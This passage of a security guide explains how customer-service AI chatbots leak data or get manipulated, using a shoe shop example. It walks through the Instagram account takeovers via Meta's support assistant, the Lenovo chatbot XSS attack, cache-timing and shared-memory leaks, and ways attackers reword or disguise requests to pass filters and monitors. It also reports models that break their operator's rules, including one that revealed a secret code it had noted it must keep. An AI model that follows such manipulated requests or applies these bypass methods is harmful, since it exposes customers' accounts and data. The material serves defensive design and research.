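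*DUMA-Bench* (2026) tests the same problem under pressure. In one task, the agent receives a demand for a customer's full file, presented as coming from a regulator, and has to leave out the protected fields. Only four of the benchmark's 35 tasks concern restricted customer records, so a model's result on them would be a rough guide at best.

All these tests measure how a model behaves. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that an evaluation should also examine which unauthorised actions remain possible, whether or not the agent took them. The shoe shop can check this without the model. A tester logs in as one customer and sends the look-up tool another customer's order number. If the tool returns the order, the shop is relying on the model to refuse every such request.

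## Proof of identity and changes to accounts

Limiting a look-up to the logged-in customer's own orders protects other customers' orders, but some people open a support chat because they can't log in. They may have forgotten a password, lost a phone or found that a thief has changed the email address on their account. The shop has to decide whether to let them back in without its usual proof of identity.

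### Why account recovery is so hard to automate

An impostor and a genuine customer will both say they can't log in, and both can explain why the old phone or email address no longer works. The genuine customer may even look more suspicious, because someone who lost a phone on holiday will be writing from an unfamiliar device in another country.

A chatbot can ask for facts, such as a postcode or the number of the last order, but a correct answer proves only that the visitor knows it. Anyone who picks up a discarded parcel label may know both. In an extreme case of this weakness, ServiceNow's software let outsiders impersonate any user whose email address they knew. Location and device are useful hints, but visitors can disguise their location.

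A one-time code sent to a phone number or email address already on the account is much stronger evidence, because an impostor would need access to that phone or inbox. But the genuine customer has often lost access to it too. One security researcher has reported earning more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, by finding customer-service agents with weak access and identity checks.

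Mistakes are also harder to undo in account recovery than in most support work. If the shop puts an impostor's email address on the account, later codes and warnings go to the impostor. When the real owner complains, she can't receive the code to prove her identity.

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask the shoe shop to recover an account, and 200 of them are impostors. The shop's check wrongly refuses 5% of genuine customers and wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. If everyone tries once, the shop turns away 490 customers and lets in 10 impostors. But impostors can try again. If each makes 20 independent attempts, about 128 of the 200 (64%) would get in. The shop could make the check stricter, but it would then turn away more than 490 customers.

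### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had long faced complaints that people with hacked accounts couldn't get help. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2024), users alleged that Meta had "decimated" its support team in layoffs and did nothing for people who lost their accounts. They cited a letter from state attorneys general about a sharp rise in account-takeover complaints.

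In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant that would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026, Meta said it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords as well as give advice. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reports that the recovery function started in the US and Canada.

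On 31 May, instructions for abusing the assistant spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, describes a video that pro-Iran hackers posted there. In the video, a hacker appeared to connect from near the victim's home, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address. After the hacker entered the code in the chat, a button for choosing a new password appeared.

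The code proved only that the hacker could read the hacker's own email, though it made this look like an identity check. If the assistant had sent the code to the address already on the account, a correct code would have been good evidence of ownership.

Meta explained the missing check in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to compare the address they gave with the one on the account and reject the request if the two differed. Because of a bug in what Meta called "a separate code path", it sent the link even when they differed. The letter describes a link and the video shows a code, but in both versions the system sent the means of resetting the password to an address the account's owner had never registered.

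The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The breach may have begun earlier. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March.

Meta discovered the abuse on the day the instructions spread, so the publicity may have alerted it. An automatic alarm could have alerted it weeks earlier, because no reset links should have been sent to unregistered addresses.

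The Maine listing puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Zack Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) puts "at least" before that figure. Meta called its Nebraska count of 37 people an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. If Meta counted the same way in every state, the national total is an upper bound too.

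The New York Times saw internal Meta documents that gave a larger figure. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that the hack affected about 34,000 accounts and that hackers breached 20,000 of them. The hackers also changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Short usernames can sell for six-figure sums, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

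The hijacked accounts included those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior official in the US Space Force, as well as the White House account from Barack Obama's presidency, which had been dormant since 2017. Hackers used the Obama account to post political messages. Anyone who got into an account could read its private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, the hackers had looked at.

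### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the hackers

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a password and a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports conflicted on whether it helped. Engadget, citing security researchers, wrote that hackers could take over accounts that used it, and The Decoder wrote that hackers had bypassed it entirely.

Meta told Nebraska that a hacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account's owner hadn't turned on 2FA. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts with any second factor. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate what the method could do and Meta had a reason to play it down, so their agreement is good evidence that 2FA kept the hackers out.

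Two-factor authentication (2FA) may not have stopped the attackers from changing passwords. An owner with 2FA could have found that the old password no longer worked and reasonably concluded that someone had taken the account, which might explain the early reports. Such password changes might also explain the gap between 34,000 affected accounts and 20,000 breached ones, since Meta's official count leaves out accounts with 2FA. Isaac and Tan don't say what happened to the other 14,000.

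The second factor worked because Instagram's login system checked it after the assistant had finished, and the assistant apparently couldn't turn it off. A chatbot that can remove the second factor for people who say they've lost their phones would let an impostor get around both checks.

### What Meta fixed

Meta told Nebraska that on the day it discovered the abuse, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had generated. It then made the owners of all potentially affected accounts prove their identity before logging in, and told affected users to reset their passwords. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

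On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the problem was fixed. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Neither report proves the fix failed. The owner of an account stolen on Sunday might not have noticed until Tuesday, and people selling stolen usernames have a reason to claim they can get more.

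The internal documents also make the shutdown seem smaller than the letter suggests. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, and leave its other AI support products running. This fits the letter if that chat was the "tool" Meta disabled. Dagens PS reported in September 2026 that Meta intended to extend the recovery function to more countries, but it's unclear whether Meta said this before or after the takeovers.

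No lawsuit or official inquiry over the takeovers appears to be public. Meta notified the attorneys general of at least Maine and Nebraska, as state breach-notification laws require, and either could still investigate. The 2024 class action predates the assistant and is about the lack of help for hacked users.

### Whether to blame the chatbot or the code behind it

In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) blamed the decision to use a chatbot at all. He expected Meta to block this particular method but thought there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". He considered chatbots built on language models not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

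Meta blamed ordinary code for the failure. Stone said some internal checks had failed but that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". If that is right, a web form using the same code would have sent reset links to the same wrong addresses.

Several kinds of evidence could show which explanation is right:

- **A direct test of the old code.** An engineer could send the recovery system an unregistered address without going through the model. If the system still issued a link, the code was at fault whatever the model did.
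- **The original design.** If Meta's engineers had assigned the address comparison to the code, the failure was a programming mistake. If they had left it to the model's instructions, Schneier's criticism applies directly.
- **The chat logs.** If the assistant refused some requests and hackers reworded them until they worked, the model's judgement was part of the security. If plain requests succeeded every time, there was no refusal to overcome.
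- **Attacks on the repaired tool.** If new wordings still get reset links sent to unregistered addresses after Meta has fixed the check, the model must have some way around it.

Meta has published none of this, but the available evidence favours its explanation. The hackers' video shows a simple, undisguised request. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete a takeover in one step. Meta has an interest in describing the fault narrowly, but it gave this explanation in writing to a state's top law-enforcement official, and a false statement there would be risky. Its promise to fix "the authentication check" also suggests that the check belonged in the code.

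Some experts called the breach prompt injection, according to *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. But one expert it quotes, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift, said the problem was a model with "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That makes the assistant a confused deputy, and the remedy is to add the missing controls in code, even if better training would also help.

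Meta's explanation doesn't excuse the design. A conventional password reset form takes a username and sends the link to the address on the account, so there is no other address to check. Meta's tool, which the company said "functioned as intended", accepted an address from the visitor, so a single failure to check it against the address on the account was enough to hand over any account without 2FA.

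Schneier's argument is stronger when the customer has no working contact on file. No simple comparison can settle those cases, so a person or a model has to weigh the customer's story, and either is open to persuasion. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick chatbots much as they trick human support staff. But a thief has to deceive employees one conversation at a time, while the Instagram flaw exposed an average of about 460 accounts a day for over six weeks.

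The benefits of automated recovery are hard to judge. Meta told the Times that its AI agents had increased the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. Most of that year came before Meta announced the support assistant, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the assistant works. It also doesn't show how many genuine owners still failed to recover their accounts, or whether any of the recovered accounts went to impostors.

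The evidence supports a narrower rule than Schneier's. A chatbot can take the request and explain the process, but it shouldn't decide whether the visitor owns the account or where to send the proof.

### A safer way to change an account

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop wants to replace the email address on her account. She has forgotten her password but can still read her old email. The shop could handle the change in this way:

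1. She tells the chatbot what she wants. The model sends the server her username and the type of change. The tool has no field for an address, so the model can't choose where the proof goes.
2. The server finds the contact details already on the account and sends a one-time link to one of them. It gives the model the same reply whether or not the account exists, so a stranger can't use the chat to find out who shops there.
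3. She opens the link and enters the new address on the shop's own page, outside the chat. The server sends a second link to the new address to check that she typed it correctly. The model never sees either link.
4. The server waits three days before making the change. It immediately notifies her at every contact on the account, and each notice includes a link to cancel.
5. If nobody cancels, the new address replaces the old one. For another 30 days, the old address can still receive a link that reverses the change and logs out everyone who is using the account.

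The hackers' request to Meta's assistant would have failed at step 2, because the link would have gone to the account's owner. Meta's promised fix checks the visitor's address against the account before any reset begins, which should also stop the attack. Leaving out the address field is safer still, because it removes the need for a check that a bug could bypass. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested a similar arrangement, in which the system sends reset emails only to established addresses and the AI has no access to the reset codes.

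The later steps protect against a thief who already has access to the old inbox. The thief can open the first link, but the owner may see the notice on her phone and cancel the change. The notices are useless if the thief controls the account's only contact, so the shop should encourage customers to add a second.

The right delay depends on how quickly owners read their messages. Suppose an owner has a 60% chance of seeing the notice on any given day. The chance that she sees it within *d* days is

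1 − 0.4<sup>*d*</sup>

which is 60% after one day, 94% after three and 99.8% after seven. Most of the protection comes in the first few days, but every genuine customer has to wait the full time. Real owners are less predictable than this, because someone who misses a notice on Monday may be on holiday all week. A longer delay would therefore help more than the formula suggests.

Delays make most sense for changes that transfer control of the account, such as replacing an email address or turning off 2FA. A password reset can take effect at once if the link goes to an established contact, because the owner keeps control of that contact and a second notice will tell her about the reset. A new delivery address for boots that ship tomorrow can't wait three days, so the shop could instead require customers to log in again and let staff handle those who can't.

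A logged-in visitor should also have to prove their identity again before changing contact details. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone may be logged in as the owner but may not know her password. The shop's server can check the password on a separate page, so the customer never types it into the chat.

### Customers who have lost the old contact

This process fails for a graduate whose university has closed her mailbox, or for a customer who has changed their phone number and forgotten to tell the shop. The server sends the proof to an address or number they can no longer use, and letting the chatbot send it elsewhere would bring back the vulnerability that the process was meant to remove.

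The problem is worse for people whose accounts have been hacked, because the thief may have already replaced the email address on file. The server would then send the proof to the thief, along with a warning that someone is trying to recover the account and a link to cancel the attempt. The shop can avoid this by keeping replaced contacts for a while and trusting a long-established address more than one added last week. The 30-day reversal in step 5 also depends on keeping the replaced contacts.

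That rule can put other customers in danger. Someone who has left an abusive partner may have replaced an old address because the partner can read messages sent there. If the shop trusts the older contact more, the partner receives the notices and can reverse the change. In both cases, the server records a new address replacing an old one, then an objection from the old address. A person would have to investigate, and might still reach the wrong conclusion.

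The shop can reduce the number of these cases by asking logged-in customers to confirm their contact details once a year, add a second contact method and save a set of single-use recovery codes. Many people won't do this before they are locked out.

For everyone else, the shop needs staff to review evidence of ownership, such as details of past payments. It also needs a longer waiting period, during which it notifies every known contact. The chatbot can collect the customer's description of what happened and pass it on. If 500 of the shop's 10,000 recovery requests each need 20 minutes of an employee's time, this takes about 167 hours a year. At Instagram's scale, the same service would need a large support team. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Jane Wong, a security researcher who lost her Instagram usernames in the attack, told Reuters that she got her account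 back in 5 to 10 minutes, but she used to work at Meta, so her experience may not be typical.

How many genuine owners a company should turn away depends on what they would lose. A customer who can't recover her shoe shop account can open another and order the same day, perhaps without her loyalty points. A small business that sells through Instagram could lose its name, messages and all its followers, so it has more reason to want a lenient recovery process, but a thief also has more reason to exploit one.

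## Leaks between users through shared pages, caches and logs

A customer who has just recovered her account may have told the chatbot her name, her old address and what she last bought. A database stores that conversation, the chatbot platform runs code on it, support staff may open it in their browsers, and the software may reuse parts of it to answer other people. The conversation can leak to someone else at any of these points, even if the shop's order look-up works perfectly.

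### A reply that runs as code in someone else's browser

A browser displays some of the text in a web page and runs the rest as code. If a chat page inserts the model's reply without checking it, any code in the reply runs in the browser of whoever opens the conversation. This flaw, called *cross-site scripting*, is much older than today's AI chatbots.

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the site's researchers found it in Lena, the GPT-4 chatbot on the computer maker Lenovo's website:

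1. The researchers asked Lena about a laptop and got it to include code in its answer.
2. The code ran in their own browser and sent its session cookies to a server they controlled. A session cookie is a piece of data that keeps someone logged in, so a thief with a copy can often use the account without a password.
3. Lenovo's server saved the reply, code included, in the conversation history.
4. The researchers asked for a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the code ran again and sent the agent's cookies.

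Cybernews warns that an attacker could have used those cookies to log in as the agent and perhaps read other customers' chats, though it doesn't report doing so itself. It also suggests that an attacker might have run system commands or installed a backdoor, but the researchers tried neither, and browsers normally prevent a page's code from doing such things. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, found no evidence that criminals had accessed customer data. Lenovo said it had taken corrective action but didn't explain what it changed.

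Lenovo's flaw was more serious than Eurostar's because the code reached an employee with access to the support system, whereas in Eurostar's case the code ran only in the tester's own window.

The researchers manipulated Lena only to get code onto the page. A similar flaw in a chatbot from the company Oct8ne apparently required no manipulation of a model. According to *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could plant a script in an emailed transcript and steal the victim's session cookies. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity (5.3 out of 10).

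The usual safeguard is to convert every reply to plain text before displaying it, so that the browser shows any code instead of running it. A shop that wants links and bold type can allow only those. The staff's screen and emailed transcripts need the same treatment as the customer's chat window. As a second layer, the site can restrict where its pages load code from and mark session cookies so that scripts can't read them.

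### One environment for several chatbots

Many operators build their chatbots on hosted platforms such as Google's Dialogflow CX, where the platform's code handles every conversation. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), a report by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in how Dialogflow CX ran Code Blocks, small programs that developers add to a chatbot's workflow.

Google Cloud customers group their services into projects, and Google ran the Code Blocks of all the chatbots in a project in one shared environment. Varonis found that a Code Block could overwrite the file that ran all the others. An attacker's version of the file then handled every message to every chatbot in the project with Code Blocks. It could copy whole conversations and make a chatbot send any text, such as a fake request to log in again.

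This attack required permission to edit one chatbot's workflow, which a contractor or someone with a developer's stolen login might have. A visitor could not have carried it out from the chat window, and it did not involve manipulating the model. Because of the flaw, someone allowed to edit a chatbot that gives out opening hours could also have read conversations with the same company's billing chatbot.

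Varonis tested the attack only in its own project and reported it to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the flaw never received a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track known flaws.

Neither company knows of any abuse, but that is less reassuring than usual because Google's logs didn't record the overwrite and an attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards. Some traces remain, such as workflow edits at odd hours or by people who rarely make them.

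Operators have received conflicting advice. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, Google says customers don't need to do anything, while Varonis says both companies recommend an audit. A company that used Code Blocks before June 2026 has good reason to check its logs.

The safeguard is a separate environment for each chatbot, which only the platform can provide. An operator can limit the damage by keeping its most sensitive chatbots in a separate project and letting few people edit them, because anyone who can edit a Code Block can run code on customers' conversations.

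### Transcripts that anyone could open

Operators keep chatbot transcripts to settle disputes and find faults. Sears Home Services, a US appliance-repair company, kept records of online chats and phone calls handled by its AI assistant, Samantha. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) describes finding three databases of these records with no password or encryption. He writes in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* that anyone with a web browser could open them.

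The databases contained about 3.7 million records from 2024 to 2026. Fowler lists 2.1 million text transcripts of chats, 1.4 million call recordings with their transcripts, and 207,000 scheduling logs. One spreadsheet contained 54,359 complete chats. Some accounts call all 3.7 million records chat logs, and Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) counts the recordings twice by reporting 3.7 million chat transcripts plus 1.4 million recordings. These figures don't show how many customers were in the databases, because the same customer could appear many times.

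The records included names, home and email addresses, and details of repair appointments. A fraudster who knew which appliance had broken and when the engineer was due could easily impersonate Sears on the phone. Some recordings lasted up to four hours because customers hadn't hung up, and they captured conversations unrelated to the repair.

Fowler reported the databases to Sears's parent company, Transformco, and someone closed public access the next day. He doesn't know how long they had been open, whether anyone else had copied them, or whether Sears or a contractor managed them. Reading the transcripts didn't require manipulating Samantha, so they would have been exposed even if the model had refused every improper request.

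Wharton also describes an attack in February 2026 on Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. An AI agent from CodeWall found 22 entry points that didn't require a login and used SQL injection to get into the database. In under two hours it had access to 46.5 million chat messages. It could also have rewritten 95 system prompts, so a malicious attacker could have changed Lilli's later answers. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone else had accessed client data. Lilli serves employees, but the same kinds of flaws could expose a public chatbot's transcripts.

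The safeguards are the same as for any customer database: a login, encryption, and strict limits on who can read it. Fowler also recommends storing less data and deleting it sooner. If the shoe shop has 25,000 conversations a month and keeps them for two years, a leak could expose 600,000 of them. Deleting them after three months would limit that to 75,000.

Deleting conversations early makes it harder to settle a dispute over a discount or an account change. The shop could keep the few conversations that involve a promise or an account change for longer, on a separate system, and delete the rest on schedule.

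### Answers reused for the next customer

Generating a new answer to every question costs money, so some software stores answers and reuses them. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) studies a common method called *semantic caching*. The software converts each question into numbers that represent its meaning. If a new question's numbers are close enough to those of a stored question, it returns the stored answer.

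Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when her boots will arrive, and it replies that they will reach 14 Mill Lane on Thursday. If the shop shares one cache among all its customers, the next person who asks when their boots will arrive could get that saved reply, including her address, instead of a new look-up of their own order. This could happen even though neither customer has manipulated anything.

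*From Similarity to Vulnerability* demonstrates a different attack, in which someone adds text to a question so that the software mistakes it for another question. A customer who later asks that other question gets an answer the attacker chose. This misleads the customer but doesn't reveal anyone's data.

The shop can prevent both by sharing only answers it has approved in advance, such as its opening hours or returns policy. It needs to cache answers that depend on a customer's records for that customer alone, or not cache them at all.

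### What a fast reply can reveal

Model providers also use *prompt caching*, which stores calculations instead of answers. A chat model's calculations for each token in a prompt depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can reuse the calculations for that part. The reply starts sooner, but its content doesn't change.

The speed of a chatbot's reply can reveal what another user wrote. An attacker sends a guess at that user's prompt and measures how quickly the reply starts. A fast start suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

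Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else was likely to have sent the same one. From each provider they collected 250 response times for new prompts and 250 for prompts that shared their first 95% with one already sent. To test sharing between customers, they sent the two prompts from different accounts. If the provider had no shared cache, both sets of times would follow the same distribution:

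*D*<sub>hit</sub> = *D*<sub>miss</sub>

The team reported a cache only if the probability of the difference between the sets arising by chance was below one in 100 million. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache between different customers.

At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to a model that converts text into numbers, not a chat model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues notified them, so the results describe 2024 more accurately than 2026.

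The team could check a guess but found no practical way to extract an unknown prompt. One wrong token breaks the match, and they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt may put the guess in the cache. If an attacker tries 1,000 possible postcodes and the timing test wrongly flags 1% of them, the attacker gets about ten false matches and at most one real one, with no easy way to tell them apart.

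A cache limited to one organisation may still be shared among a shop's customers, because all their questions reach the provider through the shop's account. How quickly one visitor gets a response could therefore depend on what another visitor asked. The risk is probably small, since most questions to a shoe shop are short, and detection in the audit fell to chance as the prompts, or the parts they shared, got shorter.

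Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep most of the speed gained from caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. A shop's chatbot is an exception, because it starts every request with the same system prompt. If the provider allows it, the shop can share the cache for the system prompt, which contains nothing about customers, and cache everything after it separately for each user. Training the model to resist manipulation wouldn't help, because the attacker gets the information from response times and can ignore what the reply says.

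### Memory that several users share

Some agents save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's assistant that records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared file. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the assistant summarises the file and reveals unpublished work. The assistant saves whatever helps it do its job better, and nothing in the system marks the note as private.

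A customer-service agent could also reveal one customer's account balance to another, as *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out. Tests that clear the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this leak. The shop needs to run one customer's conversation, leave the memory in place, and then ask questions as someone else.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, by Mudgal and colleagues, in which agents disclosed one invented user's information to another. The cause was a search that covered everyone's notes together. Any one of three controls blocked this leak:

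- a separate store for each user,
- a search limited to notes labelled with the user's identity, or
- an ownership check on the results before the model reads them.

The survey defines the requirement formally. Let *R*(*q*, *p*) be the notes that the software retrieves when person *p* asks question *q*, and let scope(*m*) be the people allowed to see note *m*. Then for every question and every person,

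*R*(*q*, *p*) ⊆ {*m* : *p* ∈ scope(*m*)}

Users can't retrieve notes they aren't allowed to see, whatever they ask. This rule covers individual notes, so if the agent combines several customers' notes into a summary, the software has to check the summary separately.

The check also has to cover every way of reading a note. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that divided agents into groups and gave each agent a level of trust. An agent without enough trust to read another group's notes could still fetch one by giving the note's identifier. An order look-up that accepts any order number has the same flaw. The flaw in the memory service was fixed the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts to fetch notes this way failed.

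These leaks can happen without manipulation, but manipulation can make them worse. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) shows that an attacker can extract other users' private questions from an agent's memory using only prompts. The ownership checks would limit that attacker to their own notes.

Shared memory can also cause wrong answers without revealing anyone's data. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that misapply one user's harmless input to another user. If a customer tells the shoe shop's chatbot to assume she wants wide fittings, and the chatbot saves that as a general rule, it may recommend the wrong boots to other customers.

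### Training on customers' messages

A company can also give a model extra training on its customers' conversations. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, lists such training as one way that one user's information reaches another. Ownership checks don't prevent this leak. A note in a database can carry its owner's name, but training spreads a message's effect across the model's internal numbers, which the company can't filter by customer.

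In the best-known case, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. The company had built it from private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, including one that analysed couples' conversations. Users soon noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in Iruda's replies, and Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

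That April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. It found that the company had used the messages of about 600,000 people without valid consent for this purpose, and had not removed names, phone numbers and addresses before training.

Iruda also chose its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences that real women in their twenties had written, so it could repeat someone's exact words without having memorised them. Users could trigger this through ordinary conversation. Current models generate new text, which makes exact repetition less likely. However, they can memorise passages from their training data, and attackers can sometimes extract these with deliberate prompts.

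The usual safeguard is to keep customers' conversations out of training unless they have agreed to it, and to have the model provider commit to the same in its contract. Removing names and numbers before training helps, but software can miss details that identify someone indirectly, such as a message about boots for the only postman in a named village. A shoe shop rarely needs to train on customers' messages, because its chatbot can retrieve the shop's policies and staff can write example answers.

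## Instructions and filters: what they stop and what they miss

Keeping customers' messages out of training protects their privacy, but it doesn't stop a visitor from getting the shoe shop's chatbot to write Python or insult a rival brand. Operators mostly rely on instructions and filters to prevent that. A chatbot can have five defences, applied in this order: an input filter, a topic check, the system prompt, the model's training and an output filter.

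### Checks before the model answers

An input filter checks the visitor's message, and sometimes the retrieved text, for signs of an attack. The simplest filters search for known phrases or for long strings of characters that might be encoded text. This takes almost no compute, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the message. David C is wary of lists of known phrases because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

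Other input filters are small language models trained on examples of attacks and ordinary messages, so they can recognise some new wordings of an attack. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the small model can't decode but the chatbot's larger model can. A filter as capable as the chatbot could decode more of these instructions, but it would make every reply slower and more expensive.

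A topic check tests whether a message is relevant to the chatbot's job. It doesn't have to detect an attack, so it can also stop a harmless request for a lasagne recipe.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The archive's US team, which received about 19,000 messages in 2025 from researchers depositing structures, built a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in. Before the chatbot searches its documents, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, classifies the message. It lets through greetings and questions about depositing structures, data formats, the archive's policies and methods in structural biology. It declines sales pitches, job applications, vendor registrations and spam.

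When the check declines a message, the archive runs one short model call instead of a search and a full answer. Chithari and colleagues give no figures for how often the check is right. Most of the people it turns away probably aren't trying to fool it, since someone sending a sales pitch has little reason to disguise it as a question about proteins. A student could still get help with biology homework, because the permitted topics are broad.

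### Instructions and the training behind them

The system prompt makes some replies more likely than others, but it doesn't check anything. The help desk's prompt lists eleven kinds of forbidden content, including staff names and internal jargon, because the chatbot's document collection includes internal material. Early versions let internal terms into replies. The team reports, based on internal testing, that rewording the prompt fixed this. Such testing is weak evidence of what would happen if someone deliberately tried to extract the terms. Removing the internal material would be safer, but the chatbot would lose context that the team considers valuable.

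The help desk also puts retrieved passages in the system prompt, where planted text did the most damage in the experiments on website chatbots. The risk is small here because the passages come from the archive's own documents.

The ranking of operator above visitor that providers train into their models is called the *instruction hierarchy*. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define OpenAI's version with sets. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be every possible reply, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest authority. The model narrows its options one role at a time:

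*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if any replies remain, and otherwise *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

Suppose the shoe shop's prompt limits its chatbot to footwear. If a visitor asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French. If the visitor asks for Python code, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the visitor's instruction. But if the prompt doesn't mention discounts, a visitor who asks for one isn't contradicting it, and the hierarchy gives the model no reason to refuse.

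Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ordering:

1. They wrote simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, each with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys the rule.
2. An attacking model wrote a message meant to break the rule, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it using the result.
3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message several times, and the training rewarded the replies that passed the program's check.
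4. Some of the tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as failure.

The fourth step matters because a model can follow most prohibitions by refusing everything. When the team left those tasks out, the average score for resisting attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The team then paid 127 people to attack the models, offered bounties for success, and let them revise their messages after each failure. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. These results are more relevant to a public chatbot than most, because the attacks targeted rules set by a higher authority. But most rules had 17 attackers. If each attacker had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time.

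Training can fail in different ways. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, read models' written reasoning and found three:

- the model overlooks the operator's instruction,
- it notices the conflict but puts the wrong side first, or
- it reaches the right decision and then writes a reply that breaks the rule.

In one example of the last failure, a model wrote that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in a summary of its instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a related problem in which the model internally gives too much weight to the user's request.

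Long conversations make the first failure more common. In one test, the system prompt told an open-weight Google model, Gemma-4-31B, to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when the request came after one unrelated exchange, but never when it came after eight. The help desk keeps only three turns of history, which should reduce this problem.

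### Checks on the reply

An output filter checks the chatbot's draft, then shows, blocks or rewrites it. It can catch a bad reply whatever caused it, including an attack that the input filter missed. When Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma only to identify the conflicting request and the rule-breaking reply, it could still do so almost perfectly. A second call to the same model can therefore help even when the first call broke the rule.

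They tested one monitor that checks the conversation while the model is writing and another that reviews the finished draft. The better of the two reduced GPT-5.3's rule-breaking by 86% against fixed attacks, but by only 45% against attacks that adapted to the monitor. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an output monitor reduced the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

Simple word filters can block harmless replies and miss real leaks. The tourism chatbot described below blocks replies containing words such as "system" or "internal", in case they reveal its instructions. Applied literally, that rule would block a reply about the city's bus system, and it would miss a leaked instruction that the model had paraphrased without those words.

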